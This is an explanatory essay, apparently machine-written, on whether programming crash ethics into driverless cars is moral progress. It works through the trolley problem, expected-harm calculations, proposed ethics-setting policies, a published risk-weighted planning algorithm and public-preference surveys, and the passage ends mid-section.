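# Whether programming ethics into driverless cars is moral progress or makes matters worse

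## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

A driverless car is a vehicle in which software does all the steering, braking and accelerating, with no human driver ready to take over. Its makers expect it to crash less often than people do, but some crashes will still happen. A few will involve a crash choice, in which the car can no longer avoid a collision and the manoeuvres still available endanger different people. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether anyone should program moral considerations into cars for these moments, and whether doing so would be an advance or make matters worse.

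The magazine Prospect describes one such case from the Moral Machine, an online survey that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built to collect public opinion on the subject. A driverless car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing. It can either stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians, two men and a woman, or steer into a barrier and kill everyone on board, a man, a woman and a young boy. Three people die either way, so anyone who prefers one outcome has to appeal to something other than the number of deaths, perhaps the boy's age or the fact that the passengers, unlike the pedestrians, chose to travel in the car.

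Some people hold that almost any considered answer to this case is better than none. The car has to go somewhere, they argue, and if nobody has thought about where, who dies is a matter of luck. Even a crude rule, such as saving the larger number, would be better than leaving it to luck.

Their opponents mostly worry about what happens when cars with different ethical rules share the road. One maker's cars might protect passengers, another's might protect pedestrians, and a third maker might let buyers pay for whichever they prefer. Cars with conflicting rules might cause more deaths than cars with no ethical rules, and letting people buy rules might shift danger onto those who cannot afford protection. In a talk that Prospect reported, the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagined a carmaker letting customers choose between two models, the Toyota Altruist and the Toyota Egoist. The audience laughed,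 but the magazine thought he was only half joking.

Both sides could be right. An ethical rule might improve a single car, compared with the same car without it, while a traffic system in which cars follow different ethical rules does worse than one in which they have none. Much of the dispute is about whether the improvement in a single car lasts once that car shares the road with all the others.

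### The trolley problem, and how a car differs from it

Most discussions of crash choices start from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway trolley is heading for five people on a track. In the version called Switch, a bystander can pull a lever to send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Bridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Either act kills one and saves five, but Roff notes in *The folly of trolleys* (2018) that most philosophers accept pulling the lever and most laypeople reject the push. The problem is to explain that difference or give up one of the judgements.

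The bystander decides on the spot, but people decide long beforehand what a car will do. Harari argued that human beings often endorse one thing in theory and do another when the moment comes, whereas a machine will do what its programmers told it to do. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, says that designers "do have the time to get it right" and so bear more responsibility for bad outcomes than a driver who swerves in panic.

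The bystander also knows exactly what each option will bring about, whereas a car's software never has that information. Roff thinks developers will most likely use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions on incomplete information. In this model, the surroundings are in one of a set of states, and the car has a set of possible actions. Sensors have limited range, blind spots and delays, so the software cannot establish which state is the true one. It assigns probabilities to the states and revises them as readings come in. It then picks the action with the best expected reward, with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones. The software repeats this process moment by moment, so the car makes a long series of small corrections rather than the single choice the bystander faces.

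Uncertainty changes the arithmetic of the brake-failure case. The usual measure is expected harm, which is the probability of an injury or death multiplied by its severity, summed over the people affected:

H(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ(a) × hᵢ

Here pᵢ(a) is the probability that manoeuvre a injures or kills person i, and hᵢ is how bad that would be. In an invented example that counts only deaths, each with a severity of 1, suppose each of the three passengers, protected by seat belts and airbags, has a 20% chance of dying if the car swerves into the barrier. Each of the three pedestrians has a 70% chance of dying if it goes straight on. Swerving then carries 0.6 expected deaths and going straight carries 2.1, so the two options are no longer tied at three lives each. But if the sensor readings give only a one-in-four chance that the shapes on the crossing are people, the 2.1 falls to about 0.53, and the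 same moral rule makes the car go straight instead of swerving.

Roff therefore concludes that the trolley problem is a distraction. Engineers would have to run a learning system through such dilemmas hundreds or thousands of times, and "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". She thinks the ethical questions that matter are about the objectives engineers give their systems. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, defends the trolley problem in Prospect as an abstraction of trade-offs found throughout ordinary driving. Where a car sits in its lane, or how aggressively it overtakes, shifts risk between cyclists, passengers and pedestrians.

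The two positions are closer than they sound. Roff is surely right that no engineer will write code for a choice between three pensioners and a boy. But a system that learns to avoid injuries has to give some weight to a passenger's injury relative to a pedestrian's, and weighting them equally is also a choice. An ethics setting, meaning a programmed rule that determines how a car distributes risk among people when a crash involves a choice, could be no more than a few such weights.

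The remaining difference is scale, which is probably the most important one for the dispute over moral progress. A human driver who swerves acts once, as in the trolley problem. Programming a car is closer to making a policy, because a company installs the same software in thousands of cars. A slight bias towards passengers therefore recurs wherever those cars go and eventually shows up in the casualty figures.

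### Three policies

If this is a policy choice, somebody has to make it. Bracanović sets out three possibilities in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, taking the names of the first two from earlier work by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller.

- A personal ethics setting is one that the owner or passenger chooses. Bracanović assumes that most people would choose selfishly, so that the car saves its passengers even at the cost of a greater number of other people.
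- A mandatory ethics setting is a single setting that the law requires in every car. He assumes that it treats everyone impartially, for example by always saving the greatest number, passengers or not.
- Under a policy of no ethics settings, cars carry no rule for choosing one life over another. In a crash choice the car simply performs its default manoeuvre, usually braking hard in its lane.

In the brake-failure case, a car with a selfish personal setting would drive straight into the pedestrians. A car with no ethics settings would very likely do the same, since it cannot brake and has no rule for swerving, but only with the selfish setting would someone have chosen that outcome. A mandatory setting that counted lives would have no basis for choosing if every death were certain, but it would make the car swerve given the invented probabilities above.

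These definitions combine who chooses the rule with what the rule is, although the two can vary independently. A self-protective setting puts the car's own passengers first, while a harm-minimising setting picks the manoeuvre with the least total expected harm, whoever bears it. An owner could choose the harm-minimising setting, and a parliament could impose the self-protective one on everybody. So one can object to selfish settings without objecting to letting people choose, and an argument for minimising harm does not by itself show that the state should compel it. Bracanović would reply that people's stated preferences make selfish choices likely, but that is an empirical claim and needs its own evidence.

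The scheme also leaves out carmakers. A carmaker might write its own rule that no law requires and no customer can change, and that rule would fit none of the three descriptions. Bracanović favours having no ethics settings because he thinks both alternatives do serious moral damage.

### What would count as moral progress

Philosophers who write about moral progress generally mean only that things are better than they were. *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, explains that this is compatible with things still being bad. Anyone who claims moral progress needs criteria for "better" and evidence that the change meets them.

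Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, likewise measure improvement against the status quo, without assuming any final goal. Driverless cars can be compared with more than one status quo, and the verdict can depend on which is chosen. A fleet with badly chosen ethics settings might be an improvement on human drivers because it crashed less, but worse than the same fleet without the settings. Since the dispute is about the settings, the relevant comparison is with the same cars running without any.

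Philosophers disagree about whether moral progress depends on how an improvement comes about. If a natural change in the environment wiped out many infectious diseases, that would be morally welcome, but Buchanan and Powell find it strange to call it moral progress when no human action caused it. A harder example is the Roman emperor Caracalla, who in 212 extended citizenship to free men throughout the empire, possibly just to raise taxes and find soldiers. Buchanan and Powell count this as moral progress in a weaker sense. In their most demanding sense, moral progress must involve people's moral powers, such as their capacity to reason about right and wrong and to act on moral motives. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) describes a broader conception under which any morally desirable change qualifies.

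If a company fits better brakes to avoid lawsuits, the case is like Caracalla's. An ethics setting might meet the demanding standard, because whoever writes it may have to think about who ought to bear a risk. But a company could also write one to increase sales.

In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) instead distinguishes progress in belief, which is a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have, from progress in practices, which is putting that deeper understanding into effect in behaviour or institutions. Software that governs thousands of cars would build a moral understanding into a practice unusually literally, even if that understanding were mistaken. A later reply to her, *The dynamics of moral progress*, holds that beliefs and institutions change together and that progress is always local.

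Sauer and colleagues prefer several criteria to one, because people who focus on a single measure can miss other things that matter. For ethics settings, three tests seem to cover most of what the two sides care about.

Under the harm test, a change counts as progress only if it leaves fewer people dead or injured. Falling murder rates and longer lives are common examples in the literature on progress, and lives saved on the road belong with them.

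The fairness test concerns how people share the remaining risk. Buchanan and Powell say structural injustice arises when important institutions unfairly discount the interests of some groups, even if nobody officially ranks those groups as inferior. Driverless cars could similarly produce structural discrimination, in which many similar decisions put one group at a stable disadvantage, whether or not anyone intends it.

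A setting passes the reasons test only if those responsible for it can state their reasons and other people can challenge those reasons. Many people came to think that morality requires justification accessible to people of different backgrounds, whereas earlier generations had relied on custom or command. Buchanan and Powell count this change as an advance in its own right.

Publishing the reasons for a setting, as this last test requires, may do nothing to improve the setting. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examined the case for thinking that moral reasoning causes moral progress and found that the available evidence supports none of that case's empirical assumptions. But publication does let the people a rule endangers find out about it and object, and there is some reason to include them in the decision. Buchanan and Powell point out that groups who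 benefit from an unjust arrangement tend to misjudge the people who suffer from it. Car buyers alone would therefore be poor judges of how much danger pedestrians should face.

A change can pass one of these tests and fail another. Bracanović quotes a hypothetical case from Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Rahwan, in which two companies sell cars that each eliminate 80% of road deaths. One company's cars split the remaining deaths equally between passengers and pedestrians, while the other's kill nine pedestrians for every passenger. If human drivers had been killing 100 people a year, 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians would now die with the first company's cars, and 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians with the second's. The two companies do equally well on the harm test but clearly differ on the fairness test.

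Whether pedestrians are worse off in absolute terms depends on how many of the original 100 dead were pedestrians. If 50 were, a fall to 18 is a large gain for them, though smaller than the passengers' gain. If only 15 were, the second company's cars kill more pedestrians than human drivers did, even though total deaths in the city have fallen by four fifths. The company could also publish its nine-to-one rule and answer every question about it, which would count somewhat in its favour on the reasons test but would not reduce the 18 deaths.

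Buchanan and Powell warn that an improvement in one area may cause regression in another, and that there may be no way to determine which outweighs the other. That seems right for cars as well. Anyone who calls ethics settings progress overall has to say how much unfairness is acceptable to save a life, and people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about that.

### Driverless services in late 2026

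Members of the public already ride in driverless cars, mostly robotaxis hailed through an app. The largest service in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Las Vegas followed within two weeks, but London, where Waymo had planned to start in September, had not yet issued a permit (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

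TrustList's *Zoox robotaxis start driving in Los Angeles, beginning in Santa Monica* reports that Amazon's Zoox has begun driving in Los Angeles, at first only for staff, families and friends, and that a public waiting list is due to follow in 2027. Several Chinese companies were already operating across many major cities by mid-2025, and Voronoi's *Where You Can Ride in a Robotaxi Today* (2025) also listed services in Seoul and Abu Dhabi.

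None of these companies appears to offer its passengers an ethics setting. The closest thing to an advantage that passengers can buy is Waymo's $29.99 monthly subscription, which Popa describes in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (2026). Its listed benefits are priority in matching riders with cars, free cancellations and 10% back in credits, none of which concerns what the car does in a crash. A robotaxi passenger owns neither the vehicle nor its software, so the company that runs the car determines whatever weight the software gives to the people inside and outside it.

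## What "leaving it to chance" means in a driverless car

People who favour ethics settings often say that the alternative is to leave the outcome of a crash to chance, but they use "chance" to mean at least three things. One is a human driver's reflex, since nobody can predict which way a startled person will swerve. Another is the default manoeuvre, in which the car brakes in its lane and hits whoever is there. A third is a lottery, in which software picks a manoeuvre at random, using odds that somebody has set. Whether an ethics setting improves on chance depends on which of these it replaces.

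### Reflexes

A driver startled by a small animal might steer into oncoming traffic and kill a family, or oversteer into a ditch and die. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, points out that neither result by itself is likely to lead to prosecution, because the driver had no time to think and no bad intent. Goodall (2014) notes in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that drivers in an emergency also have a narrow field of view and little experience of handling their car at its limits.

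Drivers' reflexes are hard to predict, but they can still favour some people over others. Goodall mentions a driver who avoids a collision by pushing a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic. If most drivers instinctively protect themselves, people outside the car bear more than an equal share of the risk, even though no driver planned it.

Lin holds the designers of a driverless car to a higher standard than a panicking driver because the car has no driver to react by reflex. People in the field seem to agree. In *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts who develop, deploy or regulate driverless cars. The experts felt that humans would ultimately be responsible for how the cars behave in collisions, and that the cars' decisions lack gut feeling, emotion and intuition.

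### Why the default is still a decision

The default manoeuvre is a matter of luck for a pedestrian, because its outcome depends on who happened to be in the lane. But it is not random to the designer, since the car will brake the same way every time it gets the same sensor readings.

Tidman (2019), in *Getting the Ethics Right* and the discussion beneath it, argues that if society refuses on ethical grounds to program cars to choose, it falls back on killing whoever is in the car's path, so that "'no decision' is, for all truly practical purposes, still a 'decision'". The argument needs only three premises, all easy to grant: a car facing a choice in a crash will do something, its makers know that a large fleet will meet such situations, and they could have installed a different response. A designer who knows this and installs hard braking has settled what happens to the people in the lane,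 even without thinking about them.

The argument makes designers responsible for the default, but it doesn't follow that they have chosen a victim. A designer who writes "brake in the lane" doesn't know who will be standing there, and the rule treats a child and a pensioner alike. The argument also doesn't settle whether the default is better or worse than a rule that compares the people at risk.

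A default can also harm people its designer never considered. In one of Lin's examples, a driverless car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it, and a truck is about to hit it from behind. The collision would give the passenger whiplash at worst. The car follows the sensible rule of avoiding a collision if it can do so safely, and turns right, out of the way. The truck then drives through the gap and kills some of the children. The car acted as if preventing whiplash mattered more than the children's lives, though no one had programmed that priority.

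The best case for a default comes from Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, who argues on physical grounds that a car should brake in a straight line and never swerve. A tyre grips the road best while it rolls without sliding, and it has only so much grip to give. Braking uses some of that grip and steering uses some too. If the two together demand more than the limit, the tyre slides, and the car is harder to control and may spin. In the usual idealisation, the braking force B and the steering force S have to satisfy

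B² + S² ≤ F²

where F is the most the tyres can supply. A gentle correction that takes 60% of the grip still leaves 80% for braking, but a sharp swerve that takes 95% leaves only about 31%. Since a swerve in a crash choice has to be sharp, the car hits whatever it hits at a higher speed. Davnall cites research in which a pedestrian struck at 50 km/h was more than twice as likely to die as one struck at 40. A spinning car may also take the impact on its side, and at 30 mph a driver's risk of dying is 25% in a side impact, compared with 3% in a frontal one.

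Davnall limits this conclusion to a well-maintained car that is the only vehicle involved, so it doesn't cover the brake-failure case from the Moral Machine. She regards a head-on encounter with a truck as much harder. Lin adds that a wet road or a tailgating driver can make hard braking dangerous. Goodall thinks that at motorway speeds, braking and swerving together is often more effective than braking alone. Braking is probably the right default for most single-car emergencies.

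Even where Davnall is right, she defends the default by comparing the risks of the alternatives, which is how people choose a policy. She also finds it plausible that it would be irresponsible to release the cars without first debating the question thoroughly.

Companies have said little about any of this in public. Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 reports from 29 companies with permits to test in California for *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*. They found no discussion of trolley cases, fairness or discrimination. The companies relied on traffic rules and on avoiding collisions. Nuro, whose delivery vehicles carry no passengers, came closest to describing an ethics setting. It said that its vehicle could put the safety of people ahead of its cargo in an unavoidable collision.

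A lottery differs from a default because someone chooses its odds deliberately. If one person is in the lane and another is on the verge, hard braking puts nearly all the danger on the person in the lane, while a fair coin toss gives each the same chance of being spared. Lin finds a lottery troubling too, because it means choosing between lives without deliberating when there may be reasons to prefer one outcome. But someone still has to deliberate about how the lottery works, including which manoeuvres to include and what odds to give each.

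### How the software picks a path

The software that steers a driverless car usually handles emergencies with the same rapid cycle of estimates and small corrections that it uses in heavy traffic and on empty roads. In each round it predicts where other road users will go next, generates candidate paths and scores each with a cost function, a formula that adds up whatever the designers want the car to avoid, such as danger, delay and jerky movement. The car follows the path with the lowest score until the next round.

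Goodall analysed crash decisions in these terms in 2014, when he could find no published research on how a highly automated car ought to crash. He argued that better sensors would not make the question disappear, as some people expected, because a car boxed in at a red light cannot escape a distracted truck driver coming up behind, however good its software. In his main example, a car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus pulls back into its own lane but causes a severe one if it doesn't.

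Goodall suggests scoring each path by its expected harm, including damage to property. He thinks the hardest technical part is estimating the probability of each harm, while judging its severity is the hardest part morally.

The car's choice can depend on how its designers rate the severity of each crash. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one team rates the head-on crash at 5 and a severe crash at 10. Squeezing past then has the lower expected severity only if the bus has a better than even chance of pulling back. If another team rates a severe crash at 20, that chance has to be above three in four. If the actual chance is between those two figures, the first team's car would try the gap and the second team's would drive into the bus, only because the teams rated a severe crash differently.

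Goodall shows that measuring severity in money isn't neutral. A car that minimised repair and injury costs would aim for the cheaper of two vehicles, or for a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. Those who had paid for safety would become the preferred targets. He recommends widely accepted rules, such as preferring injuries to deaths and property damage to injuries. Where the rules conflict or run out, the car should by default "brake and evade".

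### Weights in ordinary traffic

The same scores determine where the car drives during normal driving, so they also settle the everyday trade-offs Rahwan had in mind. Krügel (2024) notes in the dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that a car beside a painted cycle lane has to drive closer to oncoming traffic to keep away from cyclists. Braking involves a similar trade-off between the vehicle in front and the one behind. Because road space is limited, the software often cannot lower one person's risk without raising another's.

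Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely, with 4 chances in a million of hitting the cyclist and 1 in a million of hitting an oncoming vehicle, or widely, with 1 chance in a million of hitting the cyclist and 3 in a million of hitting an oncoming vehicle. If the cost function weights both collisions equally, the close pass scores 5 and the wide pass 4, so the car passes widely. If the designers double the weight on oncoming collisions because those endanger the car's passengers, the scores become 6 and 7, and the car passes closely.

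No single cyclist would notice the difference, but over ten million such passes, the fleet would hit about 40 cyclists instead of 10 and about 10 oncoming vehicles instead of 30, raising total collisions from 40 to 50. The people who changed the weight might never have discussed cyclists.

Speed works the same way. If a designer gives more weight to journey time, the car passes parked vehicles faster and does more harm if it hits someone stepping out from behind them. That weight might appear in the code under "mobility" or "efficiency", with nothing to mark it as an ethical choice.

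Carmakers know that they can make these trade-offs. Krügel describes a series of patents in which Google and later Waymo set out how a car can score manoeuvres by multiplying the size of each risk by its probability, including risks to other road users. Another Google patent, on position within the lane, describes a car moving away from a truck for its own safety even though this takes it closer to a small car on the other side. It also describes giving vulnerable road users extra room. A patent shows what a company has considered, but the cars on the road may not do either of these things.

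A legislature that wanted no ethics settings could therefore ban only rules for choosing one life over another in a crash. It would have to allow weights, because a car without them would have no way to set its distance from the kerb.

### When nobody writes the weights

Some driving software learns from human drivers instead of using a handwritten list of weights. Engineers record the drivers and train a neural network, a program with many adjustable values, until its steering and braking resemble theirs. Goodall mentions an early project at Carnegie Mellon University in which a network learned to steer from two minutes of human driving.

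A trained car still makes trade-offs, even if nobody writes them down. If the recorded drivers left cyclists little room, the car will tend to do the same, as though its designers had given little weight to cyclists' safety. Goodall worries that a network copies what people do, including instinctively protecting themselves, rather than what they believe they should do. He also warns that a manufacturer could hide a bias towards its own passengers in a complicated network, where outsiders might discover it only from long-term crash statistics.

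Ordinary recordings will contain very few crash choices. A network trained on millions of lane changes may have no example of a driver choosing between a wall and a pedestrian, so it will extrapolate from the examples it has. Roff cautions that a learning system may do something unforeseeable in a completely new situation. This brings back some of the unpredictability of a human reflex, because the designers may not know what the car will do. It still differs from a lottery, because someone knows the odds in a lottery.

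People also remain responsible for choosing whose driving to record, which recordings to discard, how to score the network's mistakes and which tests it must pass before release. Roff notes that when a car learns by trial and reward instead of imitation, engineers have to decide how to rank conflicting objectives. The experts whom Milford and colleagues interviewed in 2025 would presumably hold the people who make these choices responsible too, though choosing recordings is much less visible than writing a weight for cyclists into the code.

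Goodall proposed combining the two methods. Written rules would set the limits, a network would learn to handle cases the rules left open, and engineers would eventually extract readable explanations from the network. Pedestrians would at least know from the limits what the car must never do.

### An algorithm with its weights in the open

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) of the Technical University of Munich built a planner whose ethical weights are written as formulas rather than learned. It covers all driving situations, with crash choices as the extreme case, and works in four steps.

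1. The software generates many candidate paths and calculates, for each one, the risk it would impose on every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exposes someone to more than a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that has any.
4. The car starts on the cheapest of these paths, and the software plans again at the next time step.

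Risk in the first step is the probability of a collision, p, multiplied by the harm it would do, H. A neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go, as a spread of positions around the most probable path, and the software derives p from that. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

Δv(A) = [m(B) / (m(A) + m(B))] × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 v(A) v(B) cos α)

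H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, A and B, α is the angle between their directions, and the constants c come from American crash records. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The model therefore reflects how fragile pedestrians are without anyone adding a preference for them. It has separate constants for people with and without a vehicle around them, and it leaves out age, sex and every other personal characteristic. A road user's risk on a path is the highest value of p × H along it.

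The second step works like a speed limit. If overtaking a cyclist would push somebody's risk above the maximum, the car stays behind the cyclist, however long the delay. It may exceed the maximum only when every available path would.

In normal driving the cost in the third step is the sum of risk, discomfort and lost time. Once no valid path remains, only risk counts. The risk cost combines four terms:

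J(risk) = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all road users. Minimising it means minimising total risk, whoever bears it.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises a path that puts most of the danger on one person.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. It favours whoever would be worst off.
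- J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ is a discount for responsibility. Each person's risk Rᵢ counts for less the more that person is responsible for the danger, with rᵢ between 0 and just under 1.

Together with the maximum acceptable risk, that makes five principles. A road user can acquire responsibility by breaking traffic rules, by driving something heavy, or by having had room to avoid the collision, as in a rear-end crash. Responsibility is the most contestable of the terms. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs from one who is fleeing for his life, and no sensor is likely to tell them apart. They also intend the discount never to make a car seek out a responsible person, but it could, because J_B is an average and J_R, as they print it, is a sum. With four road users, increasing the risk to anyone whose rᵢ is above 0.25 would lower the total cost.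 The discount has to be an average too to prevent this.

They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and left out responsibility, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. For comparison they ran a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They then compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. These were lower for everybody with the ethical and selfish planners than with the standard one. The car faced about the same risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. The ethical planner moved some risk onto the car, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the car's rose.

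The results for simulated crashes were less clear. The ethical and selfish planners caused about the same total harm to other road users, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes. A planner that ignores risk is also a weak stand-in for the software in a commercial car. Still, the result suggests that a self-protective setting can impose a lot of risk on pedestrians with very little benefit to the passenger.

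The planner counts only uncertainty about where others will move, so its risk calculation leaves out anyone the sensors miss. The estimated risks may also depend on whose perspective the software uses. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that recent planners measure risk only from the car's own perspective. It tests a planner that can switch to any other road user's perspective and finds that the risks generally differ. A gap that the software rates as safe may look dangerous to a cyclist who cannot tell what the car is about to do.

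Geisslinger and colleagues leave open what the weights and the maximum risk should be. They think society should agree on the values, and that countries or even individuals might want different ones. Their formulas let people see what they would be agreeing to, which learned software doesn't.

### What people prefer in ordinary traffic

If the public is to help set the weights, its views on small risks matter. Most surveys have asked about situations in which someone is certain to die. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in a paper also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, instead asked 1,807 people in Germany about everyday driving.

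Each participant saw one of 29 pictures of a driverless car travelling between two other road users, and moved the car left or right with a slider that had 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The total probability of a collision was lowest when the car was exactly in the middle and rose more and more steeply towards either side. Krügel and Uhl varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars from one to five, sometimes replaced one of those cars with a cyclist, and told some participants that they were in the driverless car.

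Someone who cared only about avoiding collisions would have left the car in the middle. On average, participants moved it away from the vehicle with more people in it, accepting a slightly higher chance of a collision to make one less deadly. When one vehicle had five passengers instead of one and the other still had one, participants shifted an empty driverless car by only about nine positions out of 99. Those who imagined themselves on board shifted it by between six and seven, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Participants may also have given cyclists a little extra room, but the evidence was weak.

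The finding about passengers is surprising because, in earlier surveys where death was certain, people preferred to ride in cars that would protect them at all costs. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when they would probably survive, just as someone may enter a burning building to save a child if they have a fair chance of getting out. In a follow-up with 108 of the participants to check that they had understood the task, 92% knew that the middle position was safest for the driverless car.

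Participants had nothing at stake when they moved the slider, though, and Krügel and Uhl want to see the study repeated with money at stake. The sample is also more selective than it first appears. In a preprint of the same study, Krügel and Uhl (2022) report that 4,104 people took part and that they kept only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly. The results therefore leave out people who failed to grasp the odds, even though they will also be on the road.

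An earlier American study, summarised in Krügel's dissertation, suggests that people handle such odds fairly consistently. Participants had to direct danger towards either one person or a group of five. When both faced the same probability of death, about 90% chose to endanger the single person. That share fell as the group's probability of death fell, and it reached about half when the group's probability was a fifth of the single person's, which is the point at which expected deaths are equal. The answers were almost the same for a runaway trolley and for a driverless car passing road workers at very low risk.

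These surveys show what people prefer, and a majority can prefer something unfair. But they are evidence against the assumption that the public would be content with a car programmed only to minimize collisions.

### One crash, three rules

Reasonable rules can differ widely, as this invented crash shows. A car with one passenger cannot stop in time for two pedestrians in its lane. It can brake and hit them, steer into a wall, or steer onto the verge, where there is a cyclist. Each figure is a probability of death.

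| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Each of two pedestrians | Cyclist | Total expected deaths | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Hit the wall | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Take the verge | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

A car with a self-protective setting brakes, because that leaves its passenger with a risk of 0.01. A car set to minimise harm hits the wall, because that carries the lowest total risk. A car set to limit the highest risk to any one person steers onto the verge, even though this endangers a cyclist who would otherwise be safe.

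The formula of Geisslinger and colleagues can produce more than one of these answers. With the probabilities of death as the risks, and responsibility left out at first, the term for the greatest possible harm doesn't affect the choice, because someone could die in any of the three manoeuvres. That leaves average risk, which favours the wall, and equality, which favours the verge. The car takes the verge if the weight on equality is more than 22% of the weight on average risk; below that, it hits the wall. It never brakes, because the verge is better than braking on both terms.

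Accounting for responsibility can change that. Suppose the pedestrians had crossed against a red light and the designers counted their risk at half its value. The totals become 0.31 for braking, 0.42 for the wall and 0.45 for the verge. A car programmed to minimise this adjusted total would now drive into the pedestrians.

Before the draw, a lottery with equal odds would give the passenger a 0.17 risk of death, each pedestrian 0.14 and the cyclist about 0.08. The highest individual risk would be lower than under any of the three fixed manoeuvres. Expected deaths would be about 0.53, which is lower than for braking but higher than for the wall.

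As in the brake-failure case, a car with no ethics settings would do the same as the self-protective one. The two cars would act differently if the wall stood straight ahead and the pedestrians were off to one side. The default manoeuvre would then take the car with no ethics settings into the wall, at a risk of 0.40 to its passenger, while the self-protective car would steer into the pedestrians.

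## The case that some programmed ethics is progress

The case for ethics settings begins with the difference between a driver and a designer. It has four premises:

1. A human driver in a crash choice reacts without deliberating.
2. The people who design a driverless car can deliberate beforehand.
3. A rule they write can produce less expected harm than the default manoeuvre.
4. Cars will apply that rule consistently, and its authors can publish it and correct it.

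Anyone who accepts all four premises has reason to think that at least some programmed ethics would be moral progress, since the third concerns harm and the fourth concerns fairness and reasons.

Few people dispute the first premise. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* notes that drivers react to a crash within about two seconds and describes their decisions as reflexive and instinctive.

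But the first two premises show only that designers can improve on a panicking driver. A car with no ethics settings may already do that, because it doesn't panic, and whoever programmed it to brake in its lane had as much time to think as anyone writing an ethics setting. The settings have to improve on the same car without them, so the argument depends mostly on its third and fourth premises.

### Deciding in advance

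Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, explain how planning for a crash differs from reacting to one. In their main example, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a driverless car, and the collision would kill the car's five passengers. The car can escape by swerving onto the pavement, where it would probably kill an elderly pedestrian. The passengers cannot take over in time, because people are slow to shift their attention back to the road. Nyholm and Smids think that people who leave a car unprogrammed for such cases knowingly give up their responsibility to try to control what happens in traffic.

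Planners can consult citizens, lawyers, engineers and carmakers, and consider anything that seems relevant. They also have to work with risks instead of known outcomes, since the truck driver may steer back or the pedestrian may jump clear. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people who would refuse to save the passengers if doing so were certain to kill the pedestrian would accept a 1% chance of killing him.

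Planning ahead may also change which rule is right. Nyholm and Smids note that minimising expected deaths can seem a better aim for a planner than a standard for judging what a driver did in an emergency. The invented crash with the wall and the verge helps to explain why. Someone planning ahead doesn't know whether they will be the passenger or one of the two pedestrians. If q is their chance of being the passenger, their risk of death from each manoeuvre is

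Braking: 0.01q + 0.30(1 − q)

Wall: 0.40q + 0.02(1 − q)

The wall is safer for anyone whose q is below about 0.42. With two pedestrians for each passenger, the average q is one third, so the average person has a selfish reason to want the harm-minimising setting, although someone who travels everywhere by car does not.

All this assumes that the rule works, but the evidence for the third premise, that a rule can reduce harm, is thin. If Davnall is right that braking in a straight line is least risky for a car on its own, a setting that made such a car swerve would do harm. In Geisslinger and colleagues' simulated crashes, their ethical planner did about as much harm to other road users as a selfish one. The premise is most plausible for cases like the truck, where braking does little to prevent the collision. Even there, someone would have to test whether a particular rule reduces harm.

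### Fewer crashes, or better ones

Driverless cars could reduce harm by crashing less often, or by making better choices when a crash is unavoidable. Ethics settings for crashes affect only those choices. There is now strong evidence that driverless cars, or at least Waymo's, crash less often.

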